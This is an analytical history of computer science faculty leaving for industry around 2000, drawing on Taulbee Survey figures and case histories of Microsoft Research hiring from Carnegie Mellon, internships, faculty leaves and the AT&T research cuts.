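| New doctorates joining these departments | 294 (39%) | 434 (71%) | 461 (76%) |
| Tenure-track faculty hired | 394 | 293 | 279 |
| New doctorates taking tenure-track posts | 157 (40%) | 257 (88%) | 227 (81%) |

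In 2000/01, about 237 of the new tenure-track professors had not just finished a computing PhD. Even if all 138 professors who changed universities were among them, about 100 others would remain. These could have been former postdocs, people from abroad or from other disciplines, professors from departments that did not answer the survey, or people from companies. If about two-thirds of them came from companies, they would have balanced the 64 professors who left for nonacademic jobs. The survey counted those departures but did not record where experienced hires had worked before, so the net loss of professors may have been well under 64.

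During the boom, departments kept growing partly by hiring experienced people, often from other departments. After the crash, new PhDs filled most of the tenure-track posts.

### Why it felt like a crisis

An average loss of 1 or 2 percent a year could still mean a large loss for a few departments. In the 2000/01 survey, 173 departments responded and 64 people took nonacademic jobs, so at least 109 departments lost nobody in this way. If the departures had been spread at random, about eight departments would have lost two people and perhaps one would have lost three or more. The average department had 22 tenure-track professors, so three departures would have been about a seventh of them.

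Real departures were probably more clustered than that. Companies wanted some specialties more than others, and people who moved could recruit former colleagues (Carnegie Mellon's losses to Microsoft are the best-known case). The survey's loss table doesn't break departures down by department, rank or specialty, so it can't show how clustered they were, but it does limit how large the losses at top departments could have been. If all 64 departures had come from the 36 top-ranked American departments, those departments would have lost 4 percent of their 1,600 faculty in a year.

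Even so, the same 36 leading departments grew by 13 percent over the next two years, to 1,812 faculty, and each of the three ranking groups grew. That total includes postdocs and teaching staff, and a department can grow while losing its best people. But it's hard to argue that companies were emptying the top departments as a group around 2001.

The loss of a senior professor can do far more damage than a count of departures suggests, because the count gives every departure the same weight. According to the Computing Research Association, outside research spending in 2002/03 was about $325,000 per tenured or tenure-track professor in the median top-twelve department, and about $88,000 in the median department ranked below 36 or unranked. The top-twelve departments also paid more than two research assistants per professor from outside grants. When a professor with a large grant resigns, the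 department may lose the money and the students' supervisor as well as a teacher.

One resignation can also lead to several vacancies. If a professor leaves department A for a company, A may hire a replacement from B, and B may hire one from C, which is left with the empty post. The field has lost one professor, but three departments have each had to search for a new one. Growth can also start such a chain, when a department creates a post and hires a professor from another department. In 2000/01, more than twice as many professors moved between universities as took nonacademic jobs, and both numbers had fallen by about half or more by 2002/03. This is what one would expect if company hiring had led to some of the moves between universities, though departments were also creating fewer posts by then.

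Departments lost 335 faculty members in 2000/01 for all reasons combined, almost two per department, or 6 percent of faculty. Chairs had good reason to complain, because they had to replace these people while new doctorates were scarce and undergraduate numbers were soaring. But companies were not responsible for all of the losses.

The survey has no good figure for how many posts stayed empty during the boom. Zweben explained that the 1998 questionnaire had asked about unfilled positions, but the question was badly worded and the answers were unusable. Zweben and Aspray also recalled reports that several departments would hire as many good people as they could find, so they had no fixed number of vacancies to count. Departments came fairly close to their own forecasts in 2000/01, when they had predicted 5,465 faculty and ended up with 5,344.

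The loss table's biggest omission is professors on unpaid leave at companies, who still belong to their departments. The table includes the 22 people who went part-time in 2000/01, but not their reasons. A much later commentary in Communications of the ACM called leaves to industry a similar and less well-documented problem, and its author knew of no measure of them. A professor on long leave is as unavailable to teach or supervise students as one who has resigned, so the annual loss of teaching must have been greater than 1.2 percent, by an unknown amount.

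### Asking people why they moved

The counts do not include the reasons professors left. *Recruitment and Retention of Faculty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2003), which John Stankovic and William Aspray wrote for the Computing Research Association, was the main attempt in this period to collect them. The association started the study because it worried that departures for industry would harm teaching and research, according to its *Workforce & History Reports*. The study, which the NSF funded, was based on five surveys and recommended ways to hire and keep faculty. It appeared in the same year that the association declared the problem over in its annual survey.

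One of the five surveys went to 64 people who had recently changed jobs, and 38 replied. Another went to 108 department chairs, and 21 replied.

Samples like these can show which considerations come up. If several people independently mention the quality of their students or a partner's job, a department should probably pay attention. But the samples are too small to rank the motives with much confidence. Suppose 19 of the 38 job changers had named pay as a major reason. Even if the 38 had been a random sample of a large group, the true share in that group could easily have been anywhere from about 34 to 66 percent. A motive named by half of the sample and one named by a third could be equally common in the larger group.

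The people who answered were not a random sample either. More than four out of five chairs did not reply, and a chair who had just lost three colleagues had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about retention than one who had lost none. The response rate among job changers was much higher, at 59 percent. But the reasons for moving to another university may be quite different from the reasons for joining a company, and dividing the 38 replies between those two groups leaves few in each.

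A harder problem is that people who changed jobs can only explain why they moved. If most of them complain about heavy teaching, that doesn't show that it drove them out, because colleagues who stayed may complain just as much. Researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions, preferably before anyone left. The NSF's older survey on faculty mobility also relied on stated reasons, and people may prefer to say they left for the research rather than the money.

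### Pay

Universities acted as if pay mattered. Average salaries at American computing departments rose by about 3 to 3.5 percent a year in the mid-1990s, according to Andrews. They rose by 5 to 7 percent in 2000/01, about the same as the year before. The increases then fell to about 3 percent, and to around 2 percent in 2002/03. Pay rose fastest when both companies and rival universities were hiring, so the larger raises were not only a response to industry.

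As of January 2004, assistant professors in American computer science departments earned an average of $76,531, associate professors $85,555 and full professors $111,354. Averages in the top twelve departments were 9 to 12 percent higher. These salaries cover nine months, and many professors add summer pay from their research grants. Two more months at the same rate would add about 22 percent. Comparing the nine-month figures with annual company salaries therefore exaggerates the pay gap, but leaving out company shares, which could be worth a great deal or nothing, can greatly understate it.

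Working backwards through the annual increases gives an average assistant professor salary of about $65,000 in January 2000. Assistant professors had spent five or six years in graduate school and gone through a competitive job search, but this was not much more than the roughly $60,000 that companies had been offering some new bachelor's graduates a couple of years earlier.

The gap between university and company pay was wider for doctoral students. Even in the fall of 2003, the average research assistantship paid about $19,300 for the academic year in the top twelve departments and $13,500 in departments ranked below 36. In 2000, 45 percent of American computer science departments offered money beyond the normal stipend to attract students, according to Zweben and Aspray. By 2003 far fewer did, and the typical supplement was $3,000 to $4,000, about two-thirds of what it had been and too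 little to compete with a company salary.

Rising pay for new professors also created salary problems within departments. Departments had to pay the market rate to attract new PhDs, but they did not have to give existing faculty the same increase. This can narrow the gap between junior and senior salaries (compression) or leave newcomers earning more than their senior colleagues (inversion). Zweben and Aspray said that departments experienced both during the dot-com boom. Even in 2004, associate professors earned only 12 percent more than assistant professors, though they had typically worked at least six years longer. The best way for an underpaid associate professor to get a large raise may have been to get another job offer.

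Some universities will renegotiate only with faculty who have a written outside offer. COACHE, a Harvard group that studies academic careers, warned that this can backfire by making people consider the offer seriously. In its *Faculty Retention & Exit Survey*, which covers a later period and is not specific to computing, half of the respondents who had sought an outside offer in order to renegotiate ended up accepting it. A quarter of the faculty who left did so for a base salary increase of less than $6,000, so money can hardly have been their only reason. If the same was true of computer scientists around 2000, matching salaries would have kept some of them but not others.

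### Teaching loads

The survey's figures for teaching loads give only weak support to the seed-corn argument's claim that heavier teaching drives more professors out.

The reported teaching loads show no sustained increase between 2000 and 2006. Zweben and Aspray compared loads in 2000 and 2003, measured in semester courses per year. The load had fallen slightly in the top twelve departments. In other departments, the average number of courses actually taught had risen slightly, but the median and the official load were about the same. Zweben reported that the average official load had dropped from 3.5 courses to 3.1 by 2006.

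But most of the change was in enrollment, which course counts don't measure. The number of new undergraduates in these departments more than doubled in the five years before 2000, so a professor could teach the same two courses as before and have twice as many students in each, with twice as many exams to grade. In 2003, only 29 percent of departments reduced a professor's load because of the type or size of a class. Departments also commonly offered lighter loads to attract new faculty, which left other people to cover the courses.

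The crash makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of teaching pressure from the attraction of company jobs. In 2001/02, the number of faculty who left academia fell from 140 to 89, even though total enrollment in bachelor's programs rose another 11 percent and faculty grew by only 3 percent. This suggests that crowded classes alone were not enough to drive people out. Better university pay doesn't explain the drop, since salaries were rising more slowly than before. The obvious change was that companies had fewer jobs to offer.

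This is a single episode, and the overall numbers can't show which professors would have left if they had been able to. Heavy teaching may well have determined who accepted an offer when offers were plentiful, but it did not by itself produce the growing exodus that the seed-corn loop would require. The *2003-2004 Taulbee Survey* (Zweben, 2005) counted only 75 people leaving academia that year. By then professors had fewer jobs to move to, and falling enrollment also gave them less reason to leave.

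## Microsoft Research and the departments it hired from: a case history

Carnegie Mellon University's loss of researchers to Microsoft is the best documented case of its kind from the 1990s. In April 1999 the dean of its computer science school and the chairman of its computer science department complained about the losses on the front page of *The Washington Post*, and the head of Microsoft's laboratory replied with figures of his own. The newspaper picked the case because it was extreme, so it is a poor guide to how often such losses occurred but better evidence of how a company recruited academics, what it offered them, and why the two sides disagreed so strongly about the same departures.

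### How the laboratory started

In early 1991 Nathan Myhrvold, who ran advanced technology at Microsoft, wrote Bill Gates a 21-page plan for a research laboratory. According to Xconomy's *The Memo That Spawned Microsoft Research*, he proposed 30 people in the first year and 60 by the third. He called the work "applied research" and expected it to reach products within two to five years. But he thought the best researchers would refuse to join a product group, so he wanted a separate laboratory whose director would be like a university department chairman.

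Microsoft chose Rick Rashid, a Carnegie Mellon professor who led the development of Mach, an experimental operating system that Apple later built into the Macintosh. The founders describe his recruitment in *The Meteoric Rise of Microsoft Research*, an oral history by Knies that Microsoft published for the laboratory's fifteenth anniversary. Rashid thought the idea was "kind of a joke" and said no so many times that Myhrvold nicknamed him Dr. No. Carnegie Mellon was also asking him to become dean of its new school of computer science, but on August 31 he turned down the university's president and accepted Microsoft's offer.

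Microsoft announced the appointment four days later, along with a board of outside advisers. Business Wire's *Rick Rashid, developer of Mach System, joins Microsoft as Director of Research* (1991) lists Raj Reddy, Carnegie Mellon's acting dean, as one of them. Reddy was still advising Microsoft in 1999, when he complained about its hiring.

Most of the first recruits were not professors. Three language researchers from IBM had arrived before Rashid, and the first person he called was Dan Ling, a college friend who also worked at IBM. IBM was a good place to recruit. A column in Communications of the ACM describes a "mass exodus" from its research division during the 1990s. Professors were harder to persuade. When James Kajiya, a graphics researcher at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), visited for a week, the laboratory had too few people to fill his schedule, but he still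 joined.

David Heckerman, who later ran the laboratory's machine learning group, was two weeks into his first job as a professor in 1992 when Myhrvold, a high school friend, tried to recruit him. Heckerman refused, but suggested that Microsoft buy one of the companies he had founded with Eric Horvitz and Jack Breese. Myhrvold invited the three to Redmond, supposedly to discuss a purchase, and they all took jobs at Microsoft. A survey of departments would have counted at most one lost professor, because Horvitz and Breese came from their company.

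The laboratory grew from about 20 people in 1992 to about 100 in 1996. By April 1999 it had 350 researchers and planned to reach 600 within two years. It was able to recruit prominent academics. Steven Shafer had come from Carnegie Mellon in 1995, and Jim Blinn, a computer graphics expert, had come from Caltech. Michael Freedman, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had come from the University of California, San Diego. László Lovász of Yale, another prize-winning mathematician, was due to start in June.

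### What Microsoft offered

Leibovich (1999) reported in *Microsoft Skims Off Academia's Best for Research Center*, a front-page article in the *Post* on April 5, that senior researchers at Microsoft earned well into six figures, about the same as at most major universities. Salaries were therefore not the main attraction. Microsoft also offered stock options, which universities could not.

An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Someone with options on 5,000 shares at $20 makes $400,000 before tax if the price reaches $100, and nothing if it falls below $20. David Dobkin, who chaired computer science at Princeton, had lost two professors to Microsoft. The company's shares had risen so much in the 1990s that he thought it was implicitly promising to make people millionaires. He said the competition had at least been on a "level playing field" when Stanford hired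 his professors.

Microsoft's offers looked best at the end of 1999, when its share price peaked, but options granted near that peak were worth nothing for years.

Microsoft's researchers also didn't have to teach, go through the tenure process or write grant proposals, all of which many professors disliked. Shafer thought that teaching took time from research, and Josh Benaloh, a cryptographer at the laboratory, recalled that academic fights "could get pretty vicious because the pie was so small". Researchers could also get their ideas into products that millions of people used. "To me, this corporation is my power tool," Shafer said. The laboratory's language group helped build the grammar checker in Microsoft Office.

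The dozen researchers Leibovich interviewed all gave reasons other than wealth. They may have been sincere, but they were talking to a reporter at their employer's headquarters. A Microsoft recruiter said that 50 to 200 people asked about jobs each month and that 80 percent of those who got an offer accepted it. Many of these people had approached the company themselves, so the acceptance rate doesn't show what share of professors would have left if asked.

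### How Microsoft reviewed research

Managers periodically rated each researcher on the quality of their ideas and papers, and on how active they were in their field, including which conferences they had chaired. A university tenure committee would have looked at much the same things, but the managers also rated how much the work had contributed, or would contribute, to Microsoft's business.

Gates did his own, less formal review. Two or three times a year he spent a "think week" reading trade journals, memos and research papers, many of them from the laboratory. He argued with the researchers by email and told Rashid which projects excited him and which did not. His interests went beyond products. In one meeting, he and a group of researchers covered several whiteboards with equations about a concept from theoretical physics. Rashid admitted that Gates's disapproval could be demoralizing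 but thought it was healthy to be called stupid occasionally.

Researchers also had a lot of freedom in other ways. In a profile of Rashid, Microsoft (1999) described a laboratory where people chose their own problems within their discipline, asked for the money each project needed and published without anyone's approval. Microsoft was praising its own management, but the number of papers its researchers published makes the claim about publishing easy to believe.

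Microsoft could steer the research without vetting papers because it chose which fields to hire in. MIT Technology Review's *Software's Ultimate Sandbox* (1999) counted 27 core groups, almost all working on speech, language, graphics and other subjects central to personal computing. Only four people worked on theory. The company could also decide where researchers worked. In the summer of 1998 it put about 20 speech researchers, nearly its whole speech group, in the same building as the team that made speech products.

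Machine learning researchers later had a similar experience. Ling told Knies that the laboratory kept its group names vague so that it could reshuffle the groups, and that it had "reconfigured" some machine learning and theory staff to work on advertising and auctions as those became important to the company. Researchers could be free to publish whatever they found and still have less say than professors over what they worked on.

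### What each side counted

Reddy, by then dean, told the *Post* that "between 15 and 20 top people" had followed Rashid to Microsoft. Myhrvold replied that the laboratory probably hired six full professors a year and that the rest were junior professors and people with PhDs. The day after the article appeared, Rashid (1999) sent the newspaper a long letter with more figures.

| Source | Number | Who is included |
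|---|---|---|
| Reddy | 15 to 20 since 1991 | "Top people" who left Carnegie Mellon for Microsoft |
| Rashid | 4 in seven and a half years | Teaching faculty who left Carnegie Mellon for Microsoft |
| Myhrvold | About 6 a year | Full professors from all universities |
| Rashid | About 40 in seven and a half years | Teaching faculty of every rank from all universities |

Reddy's and Rashid's figures for Carnegie Mellon can both be right. Rashid said that most of the people Reddy had in mind were doctoral students finishing their degrees, postdocs or staff. Carnegie Mellon employed an unusual number of researchers who were not ordinary professors. In the fall of 1999, according to Carnegie Mellon (2005), its computer science school had about 50 tenure-track faculty, along with 40 research faculty, 74 full-time visitors, postdocs and other special appointees, and 170 technical and professional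 staff. A company could therefore hire a dozen of the school's best speech and robotics researchers without taking any tenured professors.

The loss could still be serious, because research faculty and senior staff keep large projects running, and the seed-corn argument concerns doctoral students and postdocs at least as much as professors.

Microsoft hired four professors from Carnegie Mellon's tenure-track computer science faculty of about 50, or roughly 1 percent a year. By the figures in Rashid's letter, departments nationally were losing about 1.7 percent a year to all nonacademic employers combined, so Microsoft alone was taking professors from Carnegie Mellon at roughly two-thirds of that rate.

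Myhrvold's and Rashid's figures for all universities are harder to reconcile. Six full professors a year for seven and a half years would make 45, more than the 40 or so teachers of every rank whom Rashid counted. Rashid said the *Post* was wrong and that six a year covered every rank. His total fits that reading, and Microsoft's profile of him two months later repeated it, so his version is probably correct.

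But six a year is an average over a period in which the laboratory grew enormously. Rashid estimated that around 10 percent of his researchers were former teachers. If that share stayed constant, the laboratory would have added around 30 former teachers, or about ten a year, as it grew from about 100 people in 1996 to the 420 that Microsoft reported in June 1999.

Rashid divided his figure of six hires a year by the country's 3,000 or so computer science professors and got 0.2 percent, which he told Microsoft's interviewer was "a blip". But by his own letter, only about 50 tenure-track faculty left for nonacademic jobs each year. Six hires would be about an eighth of those departures, and ten, if Microsoft was really hiring that many, would be a fifth. These shares are somewhat too high, because a few of the recruits were mathematicians or came from other fields. Still, a single laboratory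 that hired a tenth or more of the professors leaving for nonacademic jobs nationwide was a big employer of former professors, even though few left overall.

The other 90 percent of Microsoft's researchers had come from industry, from research posts without teaching, or straight from a PhD. Rashid offered this as evidence that the laboratory was not draining universities. His argument works for the people who came from IBM, but not for the new PhDs, some of whom would otherwise have become assistant professors. He did not say how many of the researchers were new PhDs.

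### The "parasite" charge

Jim Morris, who chaired Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, made the strongest accusation in Leibovich's article. "Microsoft Research has become a parasite on the academic establishment," he said. "They are eating our seed corn." He complained that Microsoft put great people where they taught nobody, and asked who would train the next generation.

Other chairmen had similar worries. Dobkin said there were not 300 extra first-rate PhDs waiting to replace the people Microsoft hired. The head of mathematics at San Diego said that someone like Freedman might have 13 or 15 top people under him, who would lose their teacher and often leave as well. Even Benaloh said he sometimes felt he was abandoning his duty to students.

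Rashid wrote that Morris considered himself "badly misquoted" and that both Morris and Reddy had disavowed their quotations. This is only Rashid's account, and both men had reasons to stay on good terms with Microsoft, which gave money to universities and asked Reddy for advice. But the other chairmen said much the same as Morris, so the argument does not depend on his exact words.

Microsoft's defenders pointed out that its researchers published openly. They wrote about 20 percent of the papers at the leading computer graphics conference in 1996, and more than 25 percent at a major programming languages conference in 1999. Universities could use these results for free, so the laboratory contributed to academic research as well as drawing on it. Morris's point was about teaching, however, and published papers do not make up for the loss of supervisors.

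They also cited Microsoft's gifts to universities, which Leibovich put at $80 million a year in cash and software. The gifts were probably worth much less to departments, because software costs almost nothing to copy. In his letter, Rashid mentioned only "millions of dollars" a year in unrestricted research grants, plus a growing program of fellowships for graduate students. The fellowships are relevant to Morris's complaint because they paid for training.

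Some of the support had conditions. Until 1998, Microsoft paid faculty $200 to give conference talks that it considered favorable enough to the company. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who taught at the University of Texas at Austin, was disgusted by a letter about getting Microsoft's support for his department. His *How "they" try to corrupt "us"* quotes the letter's advice that the key would be "clear evidence that we are using NT", the company's operating system. In an interview in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Looks to Academia for Talent* (2006), Gates said of the support, "As a whole, it's an investment for us."

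The best defense of Microsoft's hiring was probably that the company was expanding basic research while others cut theirs. Dobkin made this point despite his losses, and said the company was "not a clear-cut force for bad". Rashid added that far more professors were leaving for start-ups, where they stopped doing research. If some of Microsoft's recruits would otherwise have joined a start-up or stayed in a shrinking company laboratory, the field was better off with them at Microsoft. This argument does not apply to someone like Heckerman, who already had the academic job he wanted.

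When Reddy complained to friends at Microsoft about the hiring, they told him that it was an open market. Nobody forced the professors to leave, and Rashid noted that Carnegie Mellon had hired senior people from other universities for years. Morris had once worked at the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto. But a professor who moves from Berkeley to Pittsburgh keeps teaching. When professors leave teaching, the shortage usually harms students some years later, who had no say in the decision.

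### The people and the department after 1999

Rashid never went back to a university. He ran the laboratory for 22 years while it grew to more than 850 researchers, and in 2013 he returned to work on operating systems at Microsoft. Freedman also stayed at Microsoft, and in the mid-2000s he started a quantum computing group there, on the campus of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lovász returned to academia in 2006, at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. All three were famous enough to choose where to work, so their careers are a poor guide to what the other former professors did.

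The machine learning group published both general methods and work on problems that Microsoft cared about. Its early specialty was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows labeled with probabilities connect causes to their likely effects. If a printer has power but prints nothing, for instance, a program can use the network to calculate how likely a paper jam is. In 1995 Heckerman and two colleagues published an influential paper on learning such networks from data, a method useful in almost any field. In 1998 members of the group published papers on filtering junk email and on predicting what a customer will like from other customers' ratings. Microsoft used the group's work in Office's troubleshooting help, and later in spam filters and advertising.

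Heckerman had planned an academic career in bioinformatics, the use of computing in biology. After joining Microsoft he worked on spam and data mining instead, but by 2006 he had returned to biology and was helping to design an AIDS vaccine, which had little to do with the company's business.

Carnegie Mellon's computer science school did well by most recorded measures. It awarded 16 doctorates in 1993–94 and 33 in 1997–98, according to the university's statistics. These counts are not a fair test of the damage from the late 1990s, because most of those students had started years earlier. The amount of teaching also rose by 40 percent over the same four years, so losing even a few teachers would have hurt.

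The school had 49 tenured or tenure-track professors in the fall of 1999 and 80 six years later. That was an increase of 63 percent, while the faculty in the rest of the university grew by less than 6 percent. These counts leave out people on unpaid leave, so a few of the additions may have been professors returning from companies. Reddy had told Leibovich that a department "never can completely recover" from such losses. The school's numbers recovered easily, but new appointments do not necessarily replace the people or projects that a school loses. Reddy said that after Microsoft hired some of his speech and robotics experts, he had looked for new fields, such as electronic commerce.

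Relations between the two institutions survived the quarrel. Morris became dean soon afterwards and returned to teaching and research when his five-year term ended, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *School of Computer Science Dean Jim Morris Steps Down* (2003). Gates visited the campus in February 2004 and said that Microsoft had "benefited phenomenally" from the relationship. According to Carnegie Mellon's report of the visit, he named Rashid, Anoop Gupta, Kai-Fu Lee and Gordon Bell among the people who had joined Microsoft and kept their ties to the university. Bell had spent most of the previous decades at computer companies, and Kai-Fu Lee had also worked for other companies in between, so Microsoft had more staff with Carnegie Mellon connections than professors it had hired from there. In 2010 Microsoft put Peter Lee, a former head of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department,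 in charge of the Redmond laboratory (Microsoft, 2010).

By 2014 Microsoft's laboratories were among the largest employers of computing researchers in the world, but a job there was less secure than tenure. That September the company closed its Silicon Valley laboratory and laid off dozens of researchers. In a post titled *Microsoft SVC*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the closure a lesson in why universities are necessary. He also asked why the company had not taken a year to close the laboratory, which would have given its researchers time to apply for academic jobs.

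## Movement in both directions: start-ups, internships, leaves and returns

The quarrel over Microsoft was about people who had changed employers, but many others moved between universities and companies without resigning, or later returned to a university. Students went to companies for a summer, professors took leave to work at start-ups, and company researchers whose laboratories were shrinking became professors. Nobody kept national totals of these moves, so the evidence is mostly individual careers and figures that companies published about themselves.

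### Students who founded companies

Larry Page and Sergey Brin began working on Google in 1995 while they were doctoral students at Stanford, Page recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Google History* (2002). Their ranking method, PageRank, treats a link to a page as a vote for that page, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes. The work came out of a publicly funded research project. According to the National Science Foundation, they first tested the method on 24 million pages.

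Larry Page and Sergey Brin tried to sell their search technology before they started a company. Stanford Magazine's *Starting Up* describes how they approached the university's licensing office in 1996, and how Page then pitched the technology around Silicon Valley. Nobody would pay the million dollars they wanted, though the software company Novell reportedly offered half. David Filo, a Stanford dropout who had co-founded Yahoo, advised them to start their own company, so they took a leave of absence. If Novell had offered more, PageRank might have gone to industry without its inventors, although they had also considered asking a buyer to hire them.

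Page and Brin moved their computers off campus in 1998 and obtained an exclusive license to PageRank. Stanford kept the patent, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Sergey Brin and Larry Page*, and others there continued the research, according to Stanford Magazine's *Net Assets*. Stanford lost two possible professors. Brin had received a master's degree in 1995 and Page received one in 1998, so neither would have appeared as a dropout in the Taulbee Survey.

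There is no count of student founders. In an interview for *Fixing a busted IT research system* (Frauenheim 2004), James Foley, who chaired the Computing Research Association, said the boom had reduced the number of doctorates because students had "dollar signs in their eyes". But he inferred this from the low doctoral totals of 2002 and 2003, and he was talking mainly about people who never went to graduate school. Founders must have been a small part of the loss, since most people who leave for a company take an ordinary job.

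### Summers at companies

Internships involved many more students. A doctoral intern typically spends three months at a company and then returns to the dissertation, and some students do this several times.

The only intern figures for this period come from Microsoft. The company's research laboratory had about 200 student interns at one point in the mid-2000s. In *Remarks by Dr. Richard Rashid*, the laboratory's head said it had over 150 doctoral interns in Redmond each summer and probably more than 200 worldwide, but admitted that he no longer had an exact count. In 2006 the laboratory hired 700 interns worldwide, including 250 computer science doctoral students in Redmond, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Microsoft Research Fights Critics* (2006).

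The same summary wrongly equates those 250 students with 21 percent of all computer science PhD candidates in the United States. North American departments had about 12,000 doctoral students in 2002/03, and 250 is 2 percent of that. The 21 percent probably comes from dividing by the number of people who finished a PhD in a year. If each student interned in Redmond only once, 250 places a summer would be enough for one in six of the 1,499 people who received doctorates in 2005/06. The real proportion was lower, since some students came twice or came from universities abroad, but it was still large for one company.

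No comparable figure exists for the whole field. The closest figure is for mathematics, where 28 percent of the graduates who answered a survey in *Perspectives on Graduate Education* had done an industrial internship.

Companies also used internships to recruit. *Example Internships* (Lewis, 2005), a set of notes for language-processing students at the University of Washington, put the share of Microsoft's summer interns who ended up in full-time jobs at the company at about half. If that share held for the 250 doctoral interns, Microsoft would have recruited about 125 of them a year, or a sixth of all the new doctorates that departments reported going to industry in 2006/07. That seems high, and the one-half figure probably includes undergraduates.

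According to Lewis's notes, each group's manager decided what an intern would work on, but usually asked what the student wanted to do and tried to fit the project to the person. Microsoft generally tried to avoid intellectual property problems, which were more sensitive in its web search group than in language research. A student who spent a summer on web search could therefore probably continue working on the problem at the university, but might not be able to take the data.

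According to Morrisett, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, an internship gives students new problems and contacts but often takes their attention away from the dissertation. The three-month limit on internships kept this distraction under control. By 2019, some students had much longer arrangements with companies, sometimes to finish work they had begun as interns.

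### Professors at start-ups and on leave

Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, spent two years on leave as chief scientist of WhizBang! Labs, a start-up that trained programs to extract facts from web pages. One of its products was a database of more than 600,000 job openings collected from the web. Mitchell continued to discuss the science publicly. According to the abstract, his talk in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* was to cover the learning algorithms, including new results on learning from unlabeled data.

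Andrew McCallum also worked at WhizBang between university jobs. In 1996 he was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon, where he worked with Mitchell on WebKB, a project that tried to turn web pages into a database that computers could use. He then joined Just Research, a company laboratory in Pittsburgh, and led the team that built Cora, a search engine for research papers. According to his biography at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, WhizBang hosted Cora on its website after he moved there. McCallum says that WhizBang had 170 people and that he ran its 30-person Pittsburgh office from January 2000 to May 2002. By September 2002 he was a research professor at the University of Massachusetts, and a year later he was an associate professor there.

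Neither man would have appeared among the faculty departures in the Taulbee Survey, and McCallum kept an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon while he worked for WhizBang.

Some professors worked for companies without going on leave. Morrisett and colleagues describe the traditional arrangement as consulting one day a week and during the summer. Michael Kearns, a machine learning researcher who became a professor at the University of Pennsylvania in January 2002, did more than that. He says he began advising a trading team at the investment bank Lehman Brothers that spring and later ran it, until May 2007. By the late 2010s, Morrisett and colleagues heard of professors who split their time evenly or spent only one day a week at the university. They acknowledged that their findings came from conversations and that they had no objective measures of the trend.

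The best figures for leave come from one university and a later period. In *It's Not Just Uber* (StrictlyVC, 2016), Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said that five to 15 of his faculty took leave each year, for one to four years. "Some never come back. Most do," he said. In *Universities' AI Talent Poached by Tech Giants* (The Wall Street Journal, 2016), he said he assumed that 10 to 20 percent of the people he hired would be on leave at any time, working in industry or founding a start-up. The two estimates are consistent. If the average leave lasted two years, 10 to 30 people would be away at once, which is 10 to 20 percent of a faculty of 100 to 150.

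Carnegie Mellon in 2016 was an extreme case, so these rates don't apply to ordinary departments in 2000. The survey found that at most 1.7 percent of tenure-track professors left for nonacademic jobs in 2000/01. If leave was even a fifth as common then as it later was at Carnegie Mellon, more professors were on leave at any given time than resigned for such jobs that year.

### The break-up of AT&T's research groups

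The largest documented movement back to universities began when AT&T cut its research. When the company split up in the mid-1990s, it kept many of the computer scientists and mathematicians from Bell Labs and put them in a new laboratory, AT&T Labs, in New Jersey. About 80 percent of the early research there had a horizon of eight to ten years, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). After losing heavily on cable television and wireless, the company cut research and development spending from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, and in January 2002 let go about 200 scientists, nearly half of the core research staff.

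Others left because their colleagues had gone or because the work had changed. Peter Shor, who had shown how a quantum computer could break widely used codes, felt so isolated that he moved to MIT. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher who had paid her own way to present a paper at a conference, left for Carnegie Mellon. Avi Rubin, who had struggled to get permission to publish a paper on the Postal Service's vulnerability to computer attacks, went to Johns Hopkins. Bell Labs, which had become part of the equipment maker Lucent, was shrinking too. In October 2001 the American Institute of Physics put Bell Labs' research staff at about 600, half the 1999 number.

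Kearns had headed AT&T's artificial intelligence department, and his web page lists former colleagues and where they went. Yann LeCun, who ran a department working on machine learning and image processing, posted a photograph of his group taken just before most of its members left in early 2002. The table counts how many of these people were later at a university.

| Group at AT&T | People named | Later at a university |
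|---|---|---|
| Kearns's artificial intelligence department | 7 | 7 |
| Machine learning department | 7 | 7 |
| Other colleagues on Kearns's list | 8 | 4 |
| LeCun's department | 9 | 3 |

LeCun and the statistician Vladimir Vapnik each appear in two rows. If each person is counted once, 20 of the 29 were later at a university, one of them as a doctoral student.

That is a high rate of return, but the list probably exaggerates it. Kearns named colleagues he admired, and people who become professors stay more visible to other professors. The list omits János Csirik, one of five former AT&T researchers who wrote a journal article together (Stone, Schapire and colleagues 2003). The other four had moved to academic institutions, but Csirik had joined the investment firm D. E. Shaw. Kearns's list also gives no departure dates and covers a whole decade, so some of the people on it may have left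 well before the cuts.

LeCun's group had a different experience. LeCun's *Image Processing Research Dept* lists four of the nine at the laboratories of the Japanese electronics company NEC in 2006 and one still at AT&T. LeCun says he also went to NEC but left for New York University in 2003. So when AT&T's machine learning researchers lost their laboratory, some went to universities and others looked for another laboratory.

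Michael Littman was a professor at Duke from 1996 to 2000, spent two years at AT&T Labs, as Brown University's *Michael Littman* describes, and then went to Rutgers. He was away from university teaching for two years and never returned to Duke.

The researchers took their knowledge and working relationships with them. Stone, Schapire and colleagues were still writing together when they had five different employers. But they were no longer concentrated in one place. In a 2005 email to a reporter at The Star-Ledger, Kearns said that his group of about 15 had cost at least $2 million a year and was widely regarded as the strongest or nearly the strongest in the world. He was not a neutral judge, but his explanation for the group's strength is plausible. Once AT&T chose an area, it kept hiring in it, while a university department that has just hired someone in artificial intelligence is much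 less likely to hire another the next year. He thought the field was thriving anyway, with its talent now mostly in universities and spread across the country.

The timing favored moves to universities, because computing departments were crowded with undergraduates and wanted to grow, while few companies were hiring. Even so, the machine learning group "took many months to disperse to new positions", John Langford recalled in Communications of the ACM. If all 200 scientists had become computer science professors, they would have made up for about three years of departures to nonacademic jobs at the 2000/01 rate. Many didn't, so the actual gain was smaller.

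When laboratories closed in better times, their researchers mostly went to other companies. When Yahoo cut its research group in 2012, Microsoft hired 13 of the researchers, including Langford, and opened a New York laboratory for them. Computational Complexity's *Microsoft saves Yahoo NY researchers* (2012) notes that Microsoft had similarly started its Silicon Valley laboratory with people from Xerox PARC.

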